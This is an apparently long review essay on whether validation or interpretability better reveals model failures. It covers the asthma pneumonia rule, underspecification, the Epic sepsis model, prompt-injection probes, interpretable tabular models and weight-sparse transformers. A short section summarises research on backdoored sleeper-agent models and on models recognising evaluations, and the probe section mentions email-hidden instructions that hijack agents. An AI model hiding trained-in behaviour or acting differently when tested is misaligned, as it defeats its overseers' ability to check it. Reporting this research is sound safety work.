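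Another model in the project was a list of readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the rule matched the hospital records, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

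Held-out validation on those records could not have exposed this. The held-out patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so the rule improved the score. The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and his co-authors later fitted a more accurate model to pneumonia records. The model adds up a separate, readable contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Because the contributions were separate, an expert could correct or delete any of them.

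The asthma case is good evidence that reading a model can reveal a danger that validation misses, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The doctors noticed the rule because it contradicted something they already knew, and they might have accepted a harmful rule that sounded sensible. A tester could also have found the problem in the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. But the tester would have had to think of asthma first, whereas the doctors found the rule in the readable model without looking for it.

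### Equal scores, different models

The asthma rule was useful on the hospital records, so any model with the best possible score there would have used it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They are more concerned with underspecification, in which many models score equally well but only some of them will work elsewhere. Training picks among the equally scoring models more or less arbitrarily. Rudin values the Rashomon set because it may contain a simple model, but the set's variety also means that a developer can't tell from a score which of its models they have.

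Underspecification can affect even a model with two parameters. A standard model of an epidemic uses a transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, including any days held back for testing. But at the peak, the first version has 30% of the population infected at once and the second has about 4.5%.

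Anyone can follow this model completely and see what information is missing, even though they can't tell from it which version is right. An epidemiologist who sees the formula knows to measure how long patients stay infectious, whereas someone with only a black box's forecasts might not know what to measure.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for the same problem in large networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary photographs held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, and their scores varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so one copy could easily get 22% right and another 17%. A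 copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

A larger classifier with more training data did much better on the pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, but its copies still varied several times as much as on ordinary photographs. This increase in variation was smaller for more natural changes. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to about 26%, but its copies' scores varied only about twice as much as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Underspecification explains why some copies did worse than others, but it doesn't explain most of the fall in accuracy, which affected every copy in both tests.

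The medical results are closer to what a hospital would face. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only random choices, and tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. Their AUCs varied more on this camera than on the standard test. The copies could also differ in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often patients have the disease. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, so it gives at best a rough idea of the size of the effect.

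Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so swapping one for another barely changed performance on British participants. Performance varied far more on participants the researchers classed as "non-British", and the scores that did best on British participants were only slightly more likely to do well on this second group (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). People can read every weight in such a score and still not know which variants affect the eye, so using an interpretable model may not fix what validation misses.

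Models with nearly equal scores can also differ in how they use sensitive information. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for different jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A company screening job applications would have good reason to prefer the versions with lower correlations, but it couldn't identify them from their accuracy scores.

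More recent work finds similar differences between models of different sizes. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Both were about 89% accurate at judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For each pair of questions, the researchers used two post hoc methods to find the three words that most influenced each model's answer. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists, so one shared word gives 0.2. The average overlap was 0.17 by one method and 0.32 by the other.

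These figures probably exaggerate how differently the models work, because both methods are known to be unstable, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge. The results on confidence don't depend on either method. When asked for a confidence level, both models gave answers averaging about 99%, far above their accuracy. A hospital that planned to send uncertain cases to a doctor couldn't rely on these answers.

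### A sepsis alarm

One of the best-known external validations is of a sepsis prediction model made by Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis or later developed it.

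Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital first. Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. But in 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic had revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, later found that the original model also did much worse when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Some of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. D'Amour and colleagues raise a similar concern about a model for kidney injury. Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who need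 closer watching, so the timing of a test alone can predict illness. A model that uses such signals may score well even if it gives doctors no new information.

London could fairly say that this case supports his view, because researchers found the problem by testing the model on patients, without reading its formula, and he would have required such a test before hospitals bought it. Rudin could answer that an open and readable model would have let hospitals see from the start which inputs it relied on. Hospitals used the model for years before its first large independent test, and neither argument helps the patients treated during that time.

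### Leaving out whole datasets

Developers can imitate external validation by holding back an entire source of data instead of a random sample of cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The study tested classifiers called probes, which use a language model's internal activity to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for illegal help or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent.

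Researchers usually test such classifiers by cross-validation. They split all the prompts into five parts at random, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. The table gives the AUC for probes on four language models.

| Language model | Random split | Dataset left out |
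|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the first model, the chance that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. When one collection of attacks on AI agents was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks, and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

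Shortcuts are the obvious explanation for the gap. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so anything that identifies which dataset a prompt came from often reveals whether it is malicious. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the model's internal activity 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the gap.

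This is one workshop paper about one task, and holding out a dataset may test a probe more or less severely than real use would. The paper still matters to the wider dispute because Nanda and others want to use probes as safety tools. A probe needs validation like any other classifier. Whether explanations in general hold up on unfamiliar inputs is a separate question.

### When accuracy carries over

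The failures so far may make validation scores seem less informative than they often are. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern neural networks, and tested each one on data like its training data and on data from a different source. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, stretching the scales near 0% and 100%, and in many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation for image classifiers tested on a newly collected set of photographs, and 98.4% for satellite-image models tested on images from later years and each judged by its accuracy in its worst region.

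Accuracy often fell on the new data, but models that did better on the original test usually did better on the new data too. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples kept the same relationship between the two accuracies. This supports relying on testing, because it suggests that improving a model's ordinary test score will usually make it work better on other data too.

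These results are compatible with D'Amour's. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical scores. A line can reliably predict that a 90% model will beat a 70% model without helping anyone choose between two models that both score 76%. A buyer comparing the leading products may face a choice much more like the second.

The line is also more useful for choosing a model than for approving one. Its position depends on how the data change, so drawing it requires testing some models on the new population. A hospital with enough labelled cases to do that could instead test the model it wants to buy.

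Miller and colleagues found that the relation was much weaker when they added certain kinds of random noise to images, and when they tested classifiers for breast-cancer tissue at a new hospital. Tissue classifiers that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. Adding more variation to the training images reduced the spread but didn't remove it. This example comes from only one dataset, but it is the closest of theirs to a high-stakes decision.

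Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can reverse. Models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. They prove for a simple linear classifier that these conditions can produce large errors on new data. Medical and criminal records are often noisy and contain many irrelevant details, so the reversal may be a risk in the fields where Rudin most wants interpretable models, though nobody has shown how common it is there.

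Fomin's more recent figures fit the weaker relation. All four probes had cross-validation scores between 0.996 and 0.999, but their scores on left-out datasets differed by up to nine percentage points. The probe on the larger Qwen model beat the one on Llama in cross-validation but did clearly worse on the left-out datasets. When every model's cross-validation score is nearly perfect, those scores are little help in predicting which model will do best on new datasets.

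### Noticing an unfamiliar case

A model that fails on unfamiliar data would do less harm if it also became less confident on that data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that many networks do this. Across eight datasets, the networks' outputs moved closer to a constant as the inputs got further from the training data. This constant was roughly the best answer someone could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs seem to produce weaker activity in the later layers, so the output depends more on fixed numbers added inside the network.

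Whether this is safe depends on the constant. If 10% of the scans in the training data show cancer, the best guess without looking at a scan is a 10% chance of cancer. A network that gives this answer for every unfamiliar scan will seem to report a low risk, and doctors may send the patients home. Kang and colleagues suggest training the model so that its default answer for unfamiliar inputs is to abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. The method did well in their tests.

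They also found exceptions, including inputs altered on purpose to fool the network. The tendency may not help much with shortcuts either, because a model that relies on a familiar metal token may treat a scan containing it as ordinary.

Another approach is to check each case against the training data. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, propose that a model should flag any case that falls outside the range of its training examples. For example, if the training patients are between 25 and 60 but all the Hispanic patients among them are between 30 and 40, a Hispanic patient of 50 falls outside the range for that combination, although neither the age nor the ethnicity is unusual on its own.

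Yousefzadeh and Cao found that a considerable share of ordinary test cases fall outside in this sense, even in a dataset with only 23 inputs and more than a million examples. They stress that such cases needn't come from a different distribution than the training data. Validation covers them on average if they appear as often in the test as in use. But flagging every case that falls outside may produce too many warnings to be useful. They cite work by Balestriero and colleagues, who concluded that almost every new case falls outside when there are more than 100 inputs. Even a small image exceeds that number, since it has thousands of pixels.

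### Tests that a model can recognise

All of this assumes that a model treats a test case as it would treat the same case in use. That assumption is in doubt for the most capable language models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) found that hidden behaviour which researchers had deliberately trained into language models could survive safety training. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) found that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use.

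If a model can tell tests from ordinary use, the two are different populations, and the guarantee for one doesn't extend to the other, whatever the reason for any difference in behaviour. But a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it, and developers can check for a difference by comparing test results with records of ordinary use. Barez and colleagues see failures of this kind as a reason to look inside models, but they concede that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with them.

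### What would settle the question

Critics of validation mostly cite examples like the asthma rule, and its defenders mostly cite treatments that worked before anyone could explain them. A direct comparison would be more informative. Before a set of models is used at new hospitals, two teams could receive the same thorough test results, and one team could also read the models or study them with interpretability tools. Each team would write down where it expected each model to fail, and researchers would later compare these predictions with what happened to patients.

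The comparison would unfairly favour the readers unless the tests were good. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds of test that go beyond an ordinary validation score. Testers can report results separately for different groups, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does. Testers using these methods might well have found the asthma problem.

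If the second team predicted failures that the first one missed, that would support Rudin's view for readable models and Olah's for networks that people have to reverse-engineer. If the second team did no better, London's view would look much stronger. Researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a team that objected to every odd-looking rule would catch the harmful ones but also flag many harmless ones. The result could easily differ between a short risk score and a frontier model.

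The comparison would work best for failures that are fairly common at the new hospitals. For a failure that affects 1 patient in 100,000, a hospital would need to follow about 300,000 patients to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. For failures that rare, people would still have to decide how much to trust the model without knowing which team was right.

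## How much performance an interpretable model gives up

People wouldn't have to decide how far to trust a black box if an interpretable model performed as well. Whether one exists depends mostly on the kind of data. On tables with meaningful columns, interpretable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes, though the gap is larger with the newest black boxes. For writing text or code, researchers have built networks that are only partly readable, and the most readable of these are tiny.

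### Credit and re-arrest

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on people who had applied to borrow against their homes, and invited researchers to build a black box that predicted who would repay and then explain it. Rudin and her co-authors entered an interpretable model instead. It sorts the data's columns into small groups, such as those about missed payments, and uses a weighted sum to compute a partial risk score for each group. A second weighted sum combines the partial scores. A loan officer can see which group raised an applicant's risk, then which columns in that group were responsible.

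The interpretable model classified 73.8% of applicants correctly and had an AUC of 0.806. The best black boxes reached about 73% and 0.80. These results suggest that a lender would lose little or nothing by using the interpretable model. They don't show that it is better, because on 2,000 held-out applicants, for example, chance alone would typically move an accuracy near 73% by about one percentage point.

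Rudin compares a short rule list with COMPAS for predicting re-arrest. On records from Florida, the two make similar proportions of each kind of mistake, although the list uses only age, sex and prior offences. This is weaker evidence than the credit result, because COMPAS may not be the best black box for the task. Re-arrest and credit outcomes also both depend heavily on chance, and Rudin expects many different models to do about equally well in such cases.

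Rudin and colleagues say that, in general, most machine-learning methods predict about equally well on tabular data. Much earlier, the statistician David Hand similarly found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).

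### Additive models against newer black boxes

Black-box models for tabular data have improved since then. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that its organisers update as new methods appear. Its best-known interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a successor to the readable model that Caruana's team fitted to pneumonia records. An EBM learns a curve for each column that shows how the column's value contributes to the prediction, and it usually adds terms for some pairs of columns.

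Its rivals include boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, which add up the outputs of a long sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The newest rivals are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. They take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the labels of the other rows without further training.

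The benchmark uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of the foundation models, a model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times for every loss. An untuned random forest, a large collection of decision trees, is fixed at 1,000. Ratings don't show how large the wins are, so the benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error is than each model's, averaged over all tables.

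*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in late October 2026, with 99 methods and 51 tabular datasets. In the table below, the chances of beating the EBM are calculated from the ratings.

| Model | Rating | Chance of beating the EBM on a table | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
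| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,626 | 89% | 11.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on a tabular dataset, so its error, measured as 1 minus AUC, is 0.20. If the best method has 20.6% less error, its AUC is about 0.84. LightGBM would score about 0.81 if it trailed the best method by its average margin. An EBM therefore tends to perform only slightly worse than boosted trees, but its gap to the best foundation model is several times as large.

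The EBM gives up more performance on the 13 tables where the answer is a quantity instead of a category. Its rating there is 1,150 and LightGBM's is 1,515, so LightGBM should win about nine times in ten. Credit and re-arrest decisions usually involve categories, where the gap is smaller.

In June 2025 the best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's, and by October 2026 it was 20.6% lower. The gap between the best method and LightGBM also grew, from 8.3% to 17.1%. Both gaps probably grew because foundation models improved. Rudin's claim that most methods perform similarly on tabular data is still roughly right for EBMs and boosted trees, but not for the leading foundation models.

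Interpretable models compare better on small tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on predicting a quantity from tables with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten columns. The EBM's average rank was 2.4, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 and behind the foundation model TabPFN at 1.6. With so few rows, a more flexible model has less chance to find patterns that an EBM can't represent. But ranks don't show how far apart the models were, and the EBM's result depended partly on TabPFN, which the researchers used to choose its pairs of columns.

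An analyst can also try more than one interpretable method. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, no method was consistently best, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell from a table's characteristics which one would be. A benchmark that judges interpretable models by the EBM alone may therefore overstate how much performance they give up. Billa and colleagues didn't test black boxes, so they couldn't measure the size of any overstatement.

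### How readable the additive models are

The comparison also depends on whether people can follow an EBM. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that its curves and pair terms are often too irregular to interpret or to check against what experts know. By default, the version Koike tested includes about five pairs per column, so with 13 columns a reader has 13 curves and 65 pair maps to examine.

Koike's alternative adds up a few smooth bumps and dips, each defined by a simple formula that uses at most two columns of the data. The table below gives results for two of the study's six datasets, one on hourly bicycle rentals and the other on predicting diabetes from health indicators.

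| Model | Bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Koike's model, 15 components | 66.0 | 0.824 |

For diabetes, even a plain weighted sum does almost as well as anything else in the table. For bicycles, pairs of features matter a great deal. Eight in the morning might be busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, and a model that gives the hour and the day separate contributions can't represent this. Koike's simpler shapes capture most of the benefit but still have about a third more error than the EBM with pairs. A hospital could use the simple model for diabetes and lose almost no accuracy, while a bicycle company would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability.

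To follow a model, readers also have to understand the columns of data it uses. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets. To build a model, they took the ten most useful columns and kept the five that people understood best. They report that performance remained high. This method takes little effort and makes a model easier to follow, but the raters were volunteers, not the people who would use the predictions.

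### Images

Models that treat each column separately do well on tables partly because tables have no spatial structure to exploit. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that two columns can be swapped without losing information. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, however, destroys the picture. A useful image model has to combine neighbouring pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into objects, which a sum of separate pixel contributions can't do.

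Interpretable image networks leave this early work to ordinary layers and make only the final steps readable. Prototype networks, the kind Rudin proposed for recognising birds, compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Concept-bottleneck networks instead score the picture for named properties, such as "yellow legs" and "black wing tips" for a gull, and a simple final layer uses those scores to choose a species. If the network scores pink legs as yellow, an ornithologist can correct the score and see whether the answer changes. Training a concept-bottleneck network usually requires people to label the properties in many pictures.

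Rudin and colleagues say that many such designs "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability", even on the most challenging benchmarks. Designers usually compare their interpretable network with the black box they adapted it from. That is a fair way to measure how adding the readable steps affects accuracy, but it doesn't show that the network can compete with the best image classifier available.

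A more serious problem is that concept-bottleneck networks, like prototype networks, depend on earlier layers that nobody can interpret. If most training pictures of yellow-legged gulls show beaches, the "yellow legs" score may partly measure sand. The final layer would then look sensible even though the network relies on a shortcut.

The scores can also carry hidden information. The network can use 0.81 and 0.84 to mean different things, even though a reader would take both as "probably yellow". Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this but may lower accuracy, because the final layer can then use only the named properties. If two species differ only in bill shape and that isn't one of the properties, the network can't tell them apart. Designers can add unnamed properties to recover the accuracy, but a reader can't follow what those contribute.

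### Training a language model with few connections

Language models can be made more readable throughout, but they give up much more performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each neuron is linked to only a few others. In ordinary dense models, nearly all weights are nonzero.

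Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, they become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The share it keeps shrinks gradually during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Limiting a network's connections discourages superposition. If a sparse network spreads one feature over hundreds of neurons, it has fewer connections left for everything else. A dense network can spread features this widely without that tradeoff, because all the connections are available anyway.

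To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to choose the right command for a variable that an earlier line defined as either a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. They could remove single neurons and the individual channels through which layers read and write information, both of which are called nodes. They removed a node by fixing its activity at its average value on ordinary code, so it no longer responded to the input. An optimiser chose which nodes to remove by balancing the size of the remaining circuit against its errors on the task. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets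 if it always gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

The interpretability score is the average number of connections, or edges, in these circuits. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The model could still do the task when they removed everything outside a circuit, but its performance dropped severely when they removed only the circuit.

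### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`, and the model has to choose the closing mark. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head looks back over the text. An attention head gives every earlier position a share of its attention, then copies a weighted average of some number from those positions. Here the first neuron determines the shares, and the second neuron supplies the number to copy.
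3. If the copied number is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The head finds the right place because the opening mark gets a much higher attention score than the other positions. Suppose the opening mark scores 8 and nine other positions score 0. The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the opening mark receives about 2,981 / 2,990, or 99.7% of the attention. If the second neuron's value there is +1 for a double mark and 0 everywhere else, the copied number is about 0.997, and the text between the marks barely affects it.

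A programmer could write the same algorithm by hand, and this is as close as anyone has come to reading a language model's workings as ordinary code. But this task uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's main components to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes also respond to other things when the model processes ordinary code, so the explanation is complete only for this task.

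Gao and colleagues worked out circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In one task, the model counts open brackets. In another, it tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. To do this, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its type. When the name appears again, another head finds the place carrying that name and copies the type from there. The algorithm is sensible, but its components have about 100 edges in total, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

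The circuits may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model really computes. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, replicates the main results but presents evidence of such a mismatch. The circuits are tested with all other nodes fixed at their averages, so a circuit could do the task in these artificial conditions without being how the whole network normally does it. Gao and colleagues accept that their method is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter test.

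### The frontier and what it costs

Gao and colleagues plot each model's skill at predicting code against the size of its circuits. When they set more weights to zero without changing the total number, the circuits shrink but the predictions get worse. They call the curve of best available combinations the capability-interpretability frontier. It is a measured version of the trade-off that DARPA drew without data, though it covers only small models and simple tasks.

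Making the network wider improves the tradeoff between performance and interpretability. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider network predicted code better and had smaller circuits. The computation can be spread over more neurons, so each can have a narrower function. There are also more possible positions for the nonzero weights, and the choice of positions can store information. If the number of possible positions grows tenfold, recording each weight's position takes about 3.3 more bits.

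Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. If a dense model costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and each answer would also cost more. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers quickly and gain little when the nonzero weights are scattered, and partly because the current training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

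Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. At each step, Mistral Large 4 uses about a thousand times as many parameters as a sparse model with 50 million. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method can't produce interpretable frontier models or fully explain existing ones.

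In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits "really clean". He doesn't mainly see the work as a way to build models for general use. That makes the downside easier to accept, since researchers can learn from these models much as biologists learn from fruit flies. But the findings help people who rely on frontier models only if those models work in similar ways.

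### Bridges to dense models

To find out whether they do, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one, connected by translators called bridges. At every stage of the computation, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another part translates back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also switches from one model to the other partway through a computation, and rewards matching the output the dense model gives on its own.

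In one experiment, the researchers gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's "type of mark" channel to its value for a single mark and translated the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the other, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in `return True` as if it ended in `while True`, which should be followed by a colon. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

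These results suggest that a readable feature in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses. They don't show that the two models follow the same steps, because the researchers explicitly trained the bridges to make the models interchangeable. The dense model also had only four layers, and the researchers chose by hand which channels to change. They suggest using bridges next on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, to avoid building a sparse version of everything a frontier model does.

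### Language models with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the concept-bottleneck approach to much larger language models. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a network that has to pass its predictions through a module of concepts people can understand, so the company can list the concepts that contributed to each word the network writes. They say this doesn't sacrifice performance.

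Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model of this kind, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The company says it performs "within range of" models trained on two to seven times as much data. "Within range" could mean slightly worse or much worse, and the other models differ in more than their amount of data. Training the same network on the same text with and without the concept module would better measure how much the module reduces performance.

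*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that capability and interpretability improved together as Guide Labs increased training compute about a thousandfold, and it rejects the assumption that interpretability must come at the expense of capability. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models could improve in both respects, but their models were still at a very large disadvantage compared with dense models.

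The two groups also mean different things by "interpretable". In a weight-sparse model, researchers try to trace the computation from the input to the answer, and they have done so for a few simple tasks. In Steerling-8B, they can see which concepts contribute to the choice of a word, but nobody can follow the billions of parameters that determine how active each concept is, so the model isn't interpretable in the first, stricter sense. Researchers might see that "legal language" and "caution" contributed to a sentence without knowing why the "caution" concept was active.

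Even the list of concepts may mislead. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training seems to reward concept scores for matching labels, so the network could learn to produce the right labels while something else determines its words. Guide Labs can change the text by suppressing or amplifying a concept, which is some evidence that the concepts matter. But a concept that affects the output when forced to an extreme can still play little part in normal use.

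Much depends on how much information passes through the module without being tied to a named concept. The third-party *Steerling-8B Demo* describes the model as splitting its internal activity into known and unknown concepts. Researchers could fix the unknown concepts at their average values and measure how much worse the model became. If it barely changed, the named concepts would account for most of its output. If its output stopped making sense, the named concepts would leave out most of what the model uses.

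### Whether the cost is inherent

A language model simple enough for a person to hold in mind must give up some performance. To answer questions about thousands of towns, medicines and programming languages, a model has to store facts about them, and a few dozen rules cannot hold that many. It is less clear that a model must perform worse if people can read any part of it but cannot take in the whole.

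For tabular data, researchers could measure how much of the performance gap comes from the form of the interpretable model. Suppose an additive model's AUC is four points below that of a foundation model. The researchers could use the foundation model to predict outcomes for a million realistic synthetic rows, then train the additive model on those predictions. If the gap shrank to one point, that point would come from the additive form itself, and the other three would have come from learning from too few examples, which better methods can fix.

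Rule sets provide a hint that the first kind of performance loss is real. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) trained small neural networks on three medical tables, then evolved sets of rules to copy the networks' answers. These rules often predicted better than rules evolved directly from the original data. They sometimes beat the network too, especially on patients with extreme values who were left out of training. This is probably because the network had smoothed out some of the noise. However, the networks were very small, and boosted trees would have been a harder test.

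A foundation model can also produce the interpretable model directly. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table as input and outputs the curves of an additive model in a single step. Nobody can follow how the network chose the curves, but people can still read them and test them on held-out cases. If models made this way matched the best black boxes, it would suggest that the performance gap on tables came mostly from the methods used to fit interpretable models.

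A readable language model currently needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of equal ability. If better training and chips designed for sparse weights reduced that factor to two or three, the gap would mostly have been an engineering problem. If the factor stayed high after years of work, or grew as models became more capable, that would suggest readable models inherently need the extra computation. Gao and colleagues propose building sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which would show how the factor changes with scale.

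They also give two reasons why some of the cost might remain. A little superposition may be useful enough that any network without it is at a disadvantage. Capable models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case sparse training would produce circuits that are correct but far too large to understand.

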